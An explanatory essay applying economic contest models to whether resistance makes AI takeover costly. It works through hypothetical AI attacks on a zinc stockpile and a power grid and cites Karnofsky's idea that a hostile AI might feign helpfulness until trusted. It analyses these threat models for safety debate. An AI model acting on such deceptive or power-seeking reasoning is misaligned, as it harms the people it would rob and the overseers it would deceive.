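# Does opposition from defenders impose escalating costs on a power-seeking AI?

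## What does it mean for resistance to raise the cost of seeking power?

A power-seeking AI is an AI system that tries to gain resources or control against the wishes of the people affected. It need not be malicious. Researchers who worry about such systems mostly have in mind a capable program that has a goal its designers did not intend and could use other people's money, computers or territory to achieve it. The defenders are the people, states, firms and other AI systems that resist it. Some writers expect defenders to make aggression so costly that a rational AI would rather trade or obey the law. Others expect a sufficiently capable AI to overcome them easily. The disagreement is largely about how much aggression would cost the AI. Economists have studied costs of this kind by modeling theft, rebellion and war as contests in which each side spends resources to improve its chances of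 winning.

### An attacker, its defenders and a stockpile of zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. The AI moves first, either buying the zinc at the market price or stealing it. If it steals, the humans either accept the loss or pay to punish the theft, which means taking the zinc back and imposing fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or a loss of internet access. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from an honest purchase, and least from punished theft. The humans punish theft only when their loss from it would exceed the cost of punishment. The AI anticipates this, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it otherwise.

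In Thompson's game, the humans either punish or don't, and punishment always succeeds, so resistance can't escalate. Escalation is possible only if both sides can choose how hard they fight. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys models with this feature. In the simplest of them, two parties contest a prize of fixed value by spending money on arms. The more a party spends, the better its chance of winning the whole prize, but the money is gone whether or not it wins.

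The zinc theft fits this form. The numbers here are illustrative and come from neither paper. Suppose the prize, V, is the stockpile, worth 100 million dollars to the AI. The AI is the attacker, and its effort, A, is everything it spends on the theft, such as computing time, intrusion software, bribes and hired trucks. The defenders' effort, D, is what the mining company that owns the zinc, its insurer, the police and the AI systems that monitor the company's network put into stopping it. Both efforts are in millions of dollars. Suppose the attacker's chance of success, p, equals its share of the total effort, A/(A + D), the simplest of what economists call contest success functions. If each side spends 10 million, the attacker's chance of success is one half, and its expected gain, p × V − A, is 50 − 10 = 40 million.

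Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that p can also stand for the share of the prize that a party gets. For a party that is indifferent to risk, a one-half chance of getting all the zinc is worth the same as getting half of it for certain.

### Useful is not the same as cheap

The usual argument for expecting an AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued along these lines in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Staying switched on qualifies, since even an AI that only wants to make paperclips can't make them when it is off. Money, information and computing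 power also qualify, and most of these are forms of power or ways to get it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why this matters for safety by comparing a power-seeking agent with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas the agent would be, and it would work to undermine whatever people did to stop it.

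The scope of the argument is disputed. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and David Thorstad doubts that the existing formal proofs support the worry. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea, since an agent with randomly drawn goals would tend to favour power on several definitions of it. But often nobody could rank the agent's options by power without already knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

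Even if the argument is right, it concerns only the benefits of seeking power. A premise of Dung (2024), *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, is that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, and so an AI with such goals will try to do it. But the costs of a useful action can exceed its benefits. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, addresses this gap using an example from Bostrom, in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The benefit is tiny, so the plan is rational only if takeover costs the AI almost nothing. When success is far from certain, the AI has to weigh how bad failure would be and how well it could do by harmless means, such as a purchase in the zinc case.

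### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "escalating costs" can stand for any of three claims about the attacker and its defenders.

- **The resistance claim:** more resistance raises the effort that the attacker needs for the same chance of success. If the zinc's defenders go from 10 million to 20 million, the attacker must also go from 10 to 20 to keep an even chance.
- **The diminishing-returns claim:** against the same resistance, each further gain in the chance of success costs more than the last. With D at 10, the first 50 percentage points cost 10 million, the next 25 cost 20 million, and the 15 after that cost 60 million.
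- **The reaction claim:** the defenders add effort because the attacker does.

Let A(p, D) be the effort needed for a chance p of success against resistance D. The resistance claim is that A(p, D) rises with D. The diminishing-returns claim is that it rises ever more steeply with p. The reaction claim is about how D changes in response to A, so it describes how people behave, while the other two describe how fighting works.

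When all three hold together, the effect can be severe. Suppose the zinc's defenders start at $10 million and add 50 cents for every dollar the attacker spends, so that D = 10 + A/2. An even chance of success now costs the attacker $20 million, compared with $10 million against a fixed defense of $10 million. A 60 percent chance costs $60 million instead of $15 million. A two-thirds chance would have cost $20 million against the fixed defense, but now no amount is enough, because the attacker's chance approaches two thirds as A grows but never reaches it.

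### Total, average and marginal cost

A cost curve shows what the attacker must pay, plotted against the resistance it meets or the degree of success it wants. "What it must pay" is itself ambiguous. Total cost is the whole bill. Average cost is the bill divided by what it bought. Marginal cost is the price of one more unit, here one more percentage point of success. For the zinc, in millions of dollars:

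| Chance of success | Total cost (D = 10) | Average cost per point (D = 10) | Cost of the next point (D = 10) | Total cost (D = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 75% | 30 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 180 |

Total cost matters for whether an attack is worth making. Against a guard of 10 million, a 75 percent chance at a 100 million prize is worth 75 million and costs 30 million, so the theft is profitable. A 90 percent chance costs 90 million, which is the entire expected prize. Marginal cost matters for how high a chance the attacker should seek. Each percentage point is worth 1 million, and beyond about 68 percent the next point costs more than that. An attacker that counted its costs properly would stop there, even though the attack as a whole would still make a profit of 45 million at 75 percent.

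Average cost matters most to an attacker with many targets. Suppose the zinc is in ten warehouses, and the AI can write intrusion software for 6 million, after which each warehouse costs 1 million to empty. One warehouse then costs 7 million and all ten cost 16 million. As the AI empties more warehouses, its total cost rises, its average cost falls from 7 million to 1.6 million, and its marginal cost after the first warehouse stays at 1 million. Whether the attacker's costs are rising, falling or flat therefore depends on which of the three is measured.

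The word "marginal" can also mislead, because it can refer to one more unit of arms or to a further increase in the chance of winning. In the basic model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each extra unit of arms always costs one unit. With the simple formula above, a better chance of winning still becomes more expensive, because each extra unit of arms improves it by less. They add in a note that it might be more reasonable to let the cost of arms rise as well, through ordinary diminishing returns. For example, an attacker may run short of good chips or discreet contractors. Its costs would then rise faster for reasons that have little to do with the defenders.

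### Where the claims come apart

Small changes to the zinc case are enough to make one claim hold while another fails. These variants, too, are illustrations.

| Situation | Resistance claim | Diminishing-returns claim | Reaction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on a fixed budget surround one stockpile | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The zinc lies in a hundred sheds with identical locks, which the owner never upgrades | Holds | Fails | Fails |
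| One software flaw opens every door; the owner hires more guards after each probe | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The AI gets in through many small flaws, the easiest first; the owner pays a fixed number of guards, who never touch the software | Fails | Holds | Fails |

The relevant curve for the resistance claim plots the total cost of a given chance of success against D. The curve is horizontal if that cost doesn't change with D, as with the software flaw. If finding the flaw costs 4 million, it costs that much whether ten guards stand outside or a thousand. The owner is reacting vigorously, but is spending money on a kind of resistance that the attacker never meets.

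For the diminishing-returns claim, a flat curve means that marginal cost is constant, so total cost rises in a straight line. Breaking into fifty of the hundred sheds costs fifty times as much as breaking into one, and the fifty-first costs the same as the first. Better locks would raise the cost of every shed, so resistance still matters a good deal, but the cost per shed doesn't escalate as the thief moves down the row. A rising total cost is therefore not, by itself, evidence that further success is getting harder.

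The reaction claim is about the plot of D against A. The line is flat if the defenders fixed their budget beforehand, have already spent all they can, or haven't noticed the attack.

In the case of the many small flaws, the AI's marginal cost climbs steeply because it uses up the easy flaws, and the guards contribute nothing to the rise. An observer who saw only the AI's costs might well credit the guards, so those costs alone are a poor measure of a defence's strength. To know whether resistance raises the cost, one has to vary the resistance and see whether the cost changes.

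### Two opposed positions

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, made a case for compromise in reply to Dung's argument, in a discussion under Leong's (2024) forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. According to Barnett, a large share of social scientists, perhaps a majority, hold that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade between rational parties who can negotiate, even if they have different values or unequal strength. Barnett added that the ability an attacker needs to take over the world grows with everyone else's technology, just as a gun confers little power where others have guns. This is a version of the resistance claim in which defenders are better equipped rather than more numerous. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes seriously recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking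 companies, but argues that seizing military power is much harder than many in the field suggest.

The opposing view is that resistance stops mattering once an AI is capable enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". The book's blurb, as reprinted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, says "The contest wouldn't even be close." Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, argued for a similar conclusion in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes.

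Someone on this side can grant that war is wasteful but deny that the resistance claim holds for a strong enough attacker. They think such an attacker's costs would hardly change even if the defenders doubled their effort. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky also suggested that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to do nothing, and to be helpful and harmless while people hand it more and more responsibility, until "things are over before they start". The reaction claim would not apply in that case, because defenders who see no attack have no reason to add effort.

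## How much does each unit of resistance add to the price of winning?

The prices in the zinc example came from a simple rule, in which the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total effort. Other rules are just as defensible, and the price of near-certain victory can differ between them by a factor of sixty. To compare the rules, suppose the defenders fix their effort at D, whatever the attacker does. This leaves aside how they would actually choose D.

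### Ratios and differences

The economist Gordon Tullock used the most popular rule in a 1980 paper on rent-seeking, in which firms spend money competing for a privilege such as a monopoly. Economists call it the ratio form:

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, determines how much a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. An attacker that puts in twice as much effort as the defenders wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if it is 1, 80 percent if it is 2 and 97 percent if it is 5. The zinc example had m = 1.

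Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the chance of winning could depend on the difference between the two efforts instead. The resulting formula, the difference form, is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − A)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k corresponds to m, though its size depends on the unit of effort. If effort is measured in millions of dollars and k is 0.04, an attacker who outspends the defender by $10 million has a 60 percent chance of winning, whether they spend $20 million against $10 million or $110 million against $100 million. In the ratio form with m = 1, the attacker's chance is 67 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second.

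Hirshleifer objected that the ratio form rules out both peace and surrender. If neither side spends anything, they split the prize, but either could take all of it by spending a dollar, so peace never lasts. A side that gives up loses everything, so it never gives up entirely. Yet countries do live in peace, and some do surrender. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to fit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor that gets tired or distracted. By that description, the ratio form seems to fit a fight over one well-mapped computer network, while the difference form seems a better fit for an attempt to subdue a whole country.

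The economist Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that each formula follows from a few general conditions, or axioms. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain them. The main one is that the outcome between any two parties depends only on their own efforts and not on what third parties do. This leads to formulas of the type f(A) / (f(A) + f(D)), where f is some increasing function. A further condition then fixes f:

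- **Scale invariance:** multiplying both efforts by the same number changes nobody's chances. This gives the ratio form.
- **Translation invariance:** adding the same amount to both efforts changes nobody's chances. This gives the difference form.

Neither condition is obviously right. Scale invariance has the advantage that the odds are the same whether spending is counted in dollars or yen. Under translation invariance, with k at 0.04, a 10 percent lead gives a 51 percent chance of winning when the defenders spend 10 million and a 98 percent chance when they spend a billion. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, mentions several proposals to modify the difference form because it handles changes of scale poorly. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes the family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two conditions, with Skaperdas's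 formulas as special cases. Even the condition about third parties is empirically doubtful, since some research that Jia and colleagues cite suggests that it fails in many real contests.

### What a given chance costs

To find the price of a given chance, turn each formula around and solve for A. It helps to work with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which are 1 for an even chance and 99 for a 99 percent chance. In the ratio form the odds equal (A/D)^m, and in the difference form they equal exp(k(A − D)). So:

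- **Ratio form:** A = D × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)
- **Difference form:** A = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/k

In both the difference form and the ratio form, the price of a given chance of winning rises linearly with D, so each extra dollar of defense adds the same amount however much defense there already is. In the difference form, that amount is one dollar, whatever chance the attacker wants. In the ratio form, it depends on the chance. With m = 1, it is one dollar for an even chance and 99 dollars for a 99 percent chance.

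In both forms, resistance therefore raises the attacker's cost of winning, but the thousandth dollar of resistance costs no more to overcome than the first. Near-certainty is expensive because the odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, which multiplies the attacker's cost by about ten in the ratio form with m = 1 and adds a fixed 2.3/k in the difference form.

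The following illustration, in millions of dollars, uses m = 1 for the ratio form and k = 0.04 for the difference form.

| Chance of success | Ratio, D = 10 | Ratio, D = 100 | Difference, D = 10 | Difference, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 75% | 30 | 300 | 37 | 127 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 65 | 155 |
| 99% | 990 | 9,900 | 125 | 215 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 99,900 | 183 | 273 |

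If defenders increase their defense tenfold, the AI needs ten times as much effort to have a 99 percent chance of winning under one formula, but less than twice as much under the other.

The formulas also disagree about undefended targets. In the ratio form, an attacker can take an unguarded stockpile for almost nothing. In the difference form with these numbers, a 99 percent chance of taking it costs 115 million. Hirshleifer thought this reasonable, because a conqueror has to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. But the difference form also gives an attacker that spends nothing a 40 percent chance against a defense of 10 million. That makes no sense for a theft, so with this value of k the difference form can only sensibly describe much larger efforts.

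### How decisiveness changes the bill

In the ratio form, almost everything depends on m. This table gives the attacker's effort as a multiple of the defenders'.

| Chance of success | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 99 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 99.9% | 998,001 | 999 | 32 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

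At m = 1, an attacker that wants to be 99 percent sure of winning must spend 99 times what the defenders spend. At m = 2 it must spend about 10 times as much, at m = 5 about 2.5 times, and at m = 10 only about 1.6 times. A highly decisive technology of conflict (high m) therefore removes most of the extra spending that near-certainty requires. Anyone who argues that takeover would require ruinous spending because an AI would need to be almost sure of success is assuming that m is low.

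But defense still matters when m is high. As m grows without limit, the price of any chance approaches D, and the side that spends more wins. Hirshleifer notes that the equations of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 are this extreme case, since in them the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins. The attacker still has to match the defenders dollar for dollar, so it can't win if they have more than it can raise.

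Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that a higher m makes it easier to improve one's chance of winning. That is true for an attacker that wants better than even odds, but the first row of the table shows that one willing to accept a low chance needs more effort when m is higher. A 10 percent chance takes a ninth of the defenders' effort at m = 1 and four fifths of it at m = 10. So in a decisive contest, a strong AI that wants certainty needs less effort, while a weak one that is prepared to gamble needs more.

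Whether returns diminish from the start also depends on decisiveness, m. When m is 1 or less, each percentage point of the chance of winning costs more than the last. When m is above 1, each point costs less than the last until the attacker's chance reaches p = (m − 1)/(2m), by Hirshleifer's calculation, and more after that. This turning point is 25 percent for m = 2 and 45 percent for m = 10. In the difference form it is always 50 percent. With m = 2 and a defense of $10 million, the attacker pays about $230,000 to go from 5 to 6 percent, $150,000 to go from 25 to 26, $200,000 to go from 50 to 51, and $29 million to go from 98 to 99. A small attack is therefore poor value in such a contest, and an attacker that has reached a 25 percent chance has a reason to keep going.

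Hirshleifer argued that an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger, so the turning point should lie where the forces are equal. The difference form puts it there, while the ratio form always puts it earlier. Ewerhart makes the same case and quotes the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in support. The military historian Trevor Dupuy's curves for fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War provide some evidence, since the turning point generally fell close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small discrepancy to the better performance of German units.

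### An attacker that gets more from each dollar

So far a dollar has done the same work on both sides. A capable AI might do better than that, for instance by writing in an hour intrusion software that would take a human team a month. Suppose each of its dollars does the work of e dollars spent by the defenders. Its price in the ratio form becomes

A = (D/e) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

and in the difference form the whole bill, D + ln(p/(1 − p))/k, is likewise divided by e. Ewerhart's model of the difference form includes multipliers of this kind under the name of combat efficiency. Against the zinc's defense of 10 million, an attacker with e = 10 pays 99 million for a 99 percent chance if m = 1, about 10 million if m = 2, and 1.6 million if m = 10.

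The multiplier e scales the whole curve down without changing its shape. At m = 1, a 99 percent chance still costs 99 times as much as an even one, and in the ratio form doubling the defense still doubles the attacker's cost. But when e is 1,000, an extra million dollars of guards adds only a thousand dollars to the price of an even chance. One way to represent Yudkowsky and Soares's view in the model is to make e so large that resistance still raises the attacker's costs in proportion, but the costs are too small to notice. Barnett replies that everyone else's technology would improve too, which in the model means that e will stay fairly close to 1. The two sides could therefore reach different conclusions because they expect different values of e, even if they agree about m.

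Economists often write the advantage another way. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use p = ψA^m / (ψA^m + (1 − ψ)D^m), where ψ is the attacker's chance of winning if both sides spend the same. They suggest that in violent conflicts ψ could reflect better military technology or favorable geography. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that the defender usually has the edge, though not always. Suppose the defenders' edge is so large that the attacker wins only one time in ten at equal spending. To have the same chance of winning as it would without that edge, the attacker must spend 9 times as much if m = 1, 3 times as much if m = 2, and only 1.25 times as much if m = 10. In a very decisive contest, this kind of advantage therefore protects the defenders much less than the one-in-ten figure suggests, because the attacker can cancel it by spending about a quarter more.

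These formulas all assume that one side wins, but Jia and colleagues also describe versions that allow a draw, such as p = A/(s + A + D), where s is a positive constant. The constant can be read as the fixed effort of a third party, Nature, which wins if there is a draw. The mining company keeps its zinc in a draw, so only an outright win helps the attacker. To win with probability p, the attacker now needs A = (s + D) × p/(1 − p), so the possibility of a draw has the same effect as adding s units of guards without having to pay them.

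### What makes a conflict decisive?

The parameter m is usually interpreted as measuring how little luck matters. In this interpretation, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. If the random numbers vary a lot, m is low, and a side that makes half as much effort as its opponent will often win. As m falls towards zero, so does the effect of effort on who wins.

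*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes another interpretation, from the economists Qiang Fu and Jingfeng Lu, in which effort produces independent attempts and the side with the best single attempt wins. When m = 1, the number of attempts is proportional to effort. If the attacker makes 30 attempts and the defenders make 10, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the best, so the attacker's chance of winning is 30/(30 + 10), or three in four. When m is higher, attempts increase faster than effort. At m = 2, doubling the effort quadruples the number of attempts.

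Decisiveness also depends on how many separate encounters make up the conflict. Suppose an attacker puts in 50 percent more effort than the defenders. In one encounter with m = 1, it has a 60 percent chance of winning. If the two sides instead fight 101 such encounters, with the same ratio of effort in each, and whoever wins the majority takes the prize, the attacker wins about 98 percent of the time. Luck averages out over the many encounters, so the campaign behaves like a single contest with m close to 10. A quick raid on one warehouse could therefore be a gamble even for a strong attacker, while in a long struggle made up of many small clashes, the side able to put in somewhat more effort would reliably win. The averaging fails if the clashes aren't independent, for example because one early loss exposes the attacker's methods and spoils the rest of the campaign.

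### Estimates from real conflicts

In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of these formulas from real conflicts. A few years later Jia and Skaperdas reviewed a handful, most of which relied on a database of battles fought between 1600 and 1989. Military historians had scored each army's leadership, morale, logistics and other qualities, but they already knew who had won, which could have biased their scores.

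Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt used this database to study what helped attackers win. The average attacker had a little over twice the defender's force. At that level, a one-unit increase in the force ratio was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of winning. The increase was 45 points for an advantage in leadership, 27 for morale, 26 for intelligence and 14 for surprise, while technology had no clear effect. Rotte and Schmidt don't report m, but we can estimate it roughly. In the ratio form, one more unit of force ratio r adds about m × p(1 − p)/r to the chance of winning, p. An increase of 5 points implies an m of about 0.45 if attackers won about half the battles, and about 0.7 if they won four out of five.

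On those figures, troop numbers alone are not very decisive. But the m for soldiers is not the same as the m for effort in general, which also includes spending on intelligence and training. An attacker that could buy or copy good leadership would get more out of its spending than one that could only add troops.

More recent evidence on money points the same way. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that a 12 percent increase in military spending went with a 0.52 percent increase in the probability of winning a conflict. Treating this as the slope of a ratio-form contest at even odds, again as an illustration, gives an m below 0.2. That is too low to be the decisiveness of an actual war, because at m = 0.2 a 99 percent chance of winning would take more than nine billion times the defenders' effort, and plenty of countries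 have won lopsided victories with far less. The estimate is probably so low because a national military budget is a poor measure of effort in any one conflict. Governments spend more when they face stronger enemies, and much of what they buy is of no use against rebels, their opponents in most of the conflicts in the data.

The same difficulty affects nearly all such work, because each side adjusts its effort to how the fight is going. An army that is losing badly may withdraw, and one that is sure of winning may hold troops back. In a study of professional basketball, Hao Jia tried to deal with this by discarding games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. Coaches tend to rest their best players in such games, but there is no equally clear cutoff for wars.

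It is also hard to tell which formula is right. Jia and Skaperdas report that Sung-Ha Hwang found support for the ratio form in seventeenth-century battles. Jia's basketball data favored a third formula, close to the difference form, in which luck follows a normal distribution. For the Second World War, the battle database records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so no one can use it to fit a difference form. A survey by the psychologist William Batchelder concluded that distinguishing the logistic formula from the normal-distribution one would take an unrealistic amount of data. Military technology also keeps changing (Rotte and Schmidt divided the period since 1600 into seven eras), so an m estimated from musket battles may be a poor guide to tanks and a worse one to software.

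### Is the formula only a convenience?

Conclusions about how much effort conquest takes depend on the formula used, and economists may have chosen these formulas largely because they are easy to work with. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that convenience could explain much of the ratio form's popularity. Economists have used the difference form less because, in a number of standard models, it leaves the two sides without a stable pair of fixed efforts.

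The usual restriction on m is more questionable than the formula. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists typically assume m is no greater than 1, to ensure that a stable pair of efforts exists, and they set it to exactly 1 for most of their analysis. In this range, a 99 percent chance of winning takes at least 99 times the defenders' effort, more than at any higher m. A reader who concludes from this literature that near-certain conquest is always ruinous is therefore relying partly on a technical assumption.

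The standard formula with m = 1 also implies that extra effort by the leading side always makes each additional unit of the trailing side's effort less effective. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this suppression and propose a formula in which the leading side's effort can have the opposite effect. That seems possible in real conflicts, for instance if a heavy-handed attacker makes it easier for resistance groups to recruit.

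The main reply to the skeptic is that several independent lines of reasoning lead to the same formulas. Besides the axioms and the models of luck, Jia and colleagues derive the ratio form from detailed accounts of what the parties do. In one, firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best result gets a patent. In another, a judge weighs the evidence that two litigants have gathered. *Generalized Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) extends the axioms to parties that invest in several things at once, which is closer to the situation of an AI that spends on software, bribes and trucks. These results show that the formulas aren't arbitrary, but not that they fit a war. Jia and colleagues say that each derivation suits some applications better than others.

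Some conclusions hold even when the formula changes. Under any rule of the form f(A) / (f(A) + f(D)), the attacker needs f(A) to equal f(D) times the odds it wants. More resistance therefore always raises the effort needed for a given chance of winning, and near-certainty always takes more effort than an even chance. The linear relationship between that effort and D is less certain, because it depends on both sides having the same exponent. If the attacker's effort has an exponent of 1 and the defenders' has an exponent of 2, doubling the defense quadruples the effort needed for any given chance, so each unit of resistance adds more than the one before. With the exponents swapped, doubling the defense raises the effort needed by only 41 percent, and each further unit adds less. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's more general function for offense and defense also lets the balance shift as both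 sides invest more.

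## Do defenders fight harder as the attack grows?

The earlier figures are for a defense of fixed size. In practice, the mining company and its allies would decide how much to spend on defense based on the size of the attack. In the simplest contest model, they spend more as the attack grows, but only up to a point, after which they start to spend less.

### The best response to an attack

Suppose the zinc is worth V = 100 million dollars to its owners as well as to the AI, m is 1, and each unit of effort costs either side 1 million. The defenders keep the zinc with probability D/(A + D), so their expected gain is

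V × D/(A + D) − D

One more unit of defense adds V × A/(A + D)² to the expected value of what they keep, and costs 1. They do best to keep adding units until the two are equal, which happens when (A + D)² = VA, or

D = √(VA) − A

This is the defenders' best response, the effort that serves them best given what the attacker puts in.

| Attack (A) | Best response (D) | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
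| 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

Resistance grows until the attack reaches a quarter of the prize's value, then shrinks, reaching zero when the attack equals the prize's full value. A few guards make the zinc fairly safe from a small attack, so adding more would help little. More guards would hardly improve the odds against a huge attack, so the owners do better to save their money. Economists call this decline in resistance the discouragement effect.

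If the defenders can see the attack and respond in this way, the attacker's cost curve changes a good deal. The attacker's chance of success is then √(A/V), so a chance of p costs V × p². The table compares this cost with the cost of attacking the fixed guard of 10 million used earlier.

| Chance of success | Cost against a fixed D of 10 | Cost against defenders who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
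| 75% | 30 | 56 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 |
| 99% | 990 | 98 |

When defenders respond to the attack, an even chance of taking the zinc becomes more expensive for the attacker. Near-certainty becomes about ten times cheaper, because defenders stop protecting zinc they expect to lose. In the earlier example, the owner added 50 cents of defense for every dollar of attack, but no sensible owner would keep doing that to protect zinc worth $100 million.

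An attacker has no reason to push the defenders past the turning point if it values winning as much as they do and uses the same resources per unit of effort. Its expected gain, √(VA) − A, is highest at A = 25, where it has an even chance of winning and the defenders are fighting their hardest. It gains from pushing further, to where they fight less hard, only if it values winning more than they do or uses fewer resources per unit of effort.

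### When survival is at stake

One objection is that defenders facing a takeover would never become discouraged, because their own survival is at stake. The formula can accommodate this if V stands for what the defenders would lose. The turning point is still at V/4, but V is now enormous.

The reaction claim is most convincing in a case like this one. Suppose an AI attacks a country's electricity grid, which is worth a trillion dollars to the defenders. They spend more on defense as the attack grows, until it reaches $250 billion, and over most of that range they heavily outspend the attacker. They spend $90 billion against a $10 billion attack, and quadrupling the attack only doubles its chance of success, from 10 to 20 percent. If the grid were worth only a tenth as much to the AI as to the defenders, the AI's best opening move would be a $2.5 billion attack with a 5 percent chance of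 success.

But the defenders may not have $90 billion to spend. Suppose they can raise at most $50 billion in time, counting staff and equipment as well as cash. An attack of $2.8 billion is then enough to make them use all of it.

| Attack ($ billion) | Best response, no limit | Best response, limit of 50 | Attacker's chance, no limit | Attacker's chance, limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 3% | 3% |
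| 10 | 90 | 50 | 10% | 17% |
| 40 | 160 | 50 | 20% | 44% |
| 250 | 250 | 50 | 50% | 83% |

Once the defenders are fully mobilized, D stops rising and the attacker again faces a fixed defense. An even chance of winning then costs it $50 billion instead of $250 billion. If the grid is worth a trillion dollars to the AI too, its best attack costs $174 billion instead of $250 billion, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 78 percent.

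In the extreme case, defenders care only about survival, so they commit all their resources to meeting the first serious attack they notice. Their resistance is then already as strong as it can be, so it doesn't escalate when the stakes rise further.

### When effort costs one side less

Suppose the attacker now pays c for each unit of effort instead of 1, while the defenders still pay 1, and both sides choose their effort at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's effort is the best response to the other's. The attacker adds effort until V × D/(A + D)² = c, and the defenders add effort until V × A/(A + D)² = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives D = cA. The attacker spends cA and the defenders spend D, so both spend the same amount, V × c/(1 + c)². The attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + c).

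For V = 100, in millions of dollars:

| Attacker's unit cost | Attacker's units of effort | Each side's spending | Attacker's chance | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 8.3 | 91% | 83 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 1.0 | 99% | 98 |

Defenders resist less as the attacker becomes more efficient. They cut their spending from 25 million to 1 million, while the attacker puts in more effort for less money. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) gives an equivalent formula, in which one contestant has more ability instead of lower costs.

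Defenders can offset the attacker's cost advantage if they have more at stake. The odds depend on each side's unit cost divided by what the prize is worth to it. Suppose the zinc is worth 100 million to the AI, and losing it would cost the defenders 10 billion because their factories would close. If the AI's unit cost is 0.01 and the defenders' is 1, the AI's hundredfold cost advantage and the defenders' hundredfold larger stake cancel out, so each side wins half the time. The AI spends 25 million and the defenders spend 2.5 billion, if they have that much.

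With only two contestants, neither drops out completely in equilibrium, but a third may. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a contestant in a three-way contest stays out if its ratio of unit cost to prize value exceeds the sum of the other two ratios. Suppose two rival companies both claim the zinc, with unit costs of 1 and 1.2, and the prize is worth the same to everyone. Against an AI with a unit cost of 1, both companies fight, since 1.2 is less than 1 + 1. If the AI's cost falls to 0.1, the second company gives up. (Each company here wants the zinc for itself. Companies that defend it jointly have a different problem, since each may leave the work to the other.)

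### Who gains by moving first

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that when a contestant can commit its effort in advance, a favorite (the side more likely to win) commits more than it would in the Nash equilibrium, and an underdog commits less.

An attacker that moves first can gain by spending enough that the defenders' best response is to give up. Suppose each unit costs the attacker 0.5 million, which makes it the favorite. If both sides move at once, in equilibrium it puts in 44 units for 22 million and wins two times in three, for an expected net gain of 44 million. If it moves first, it does better to put in 100 units for 50 million. The defenders see this and give up, so the attacker makes a net gain of 50 million for certain.

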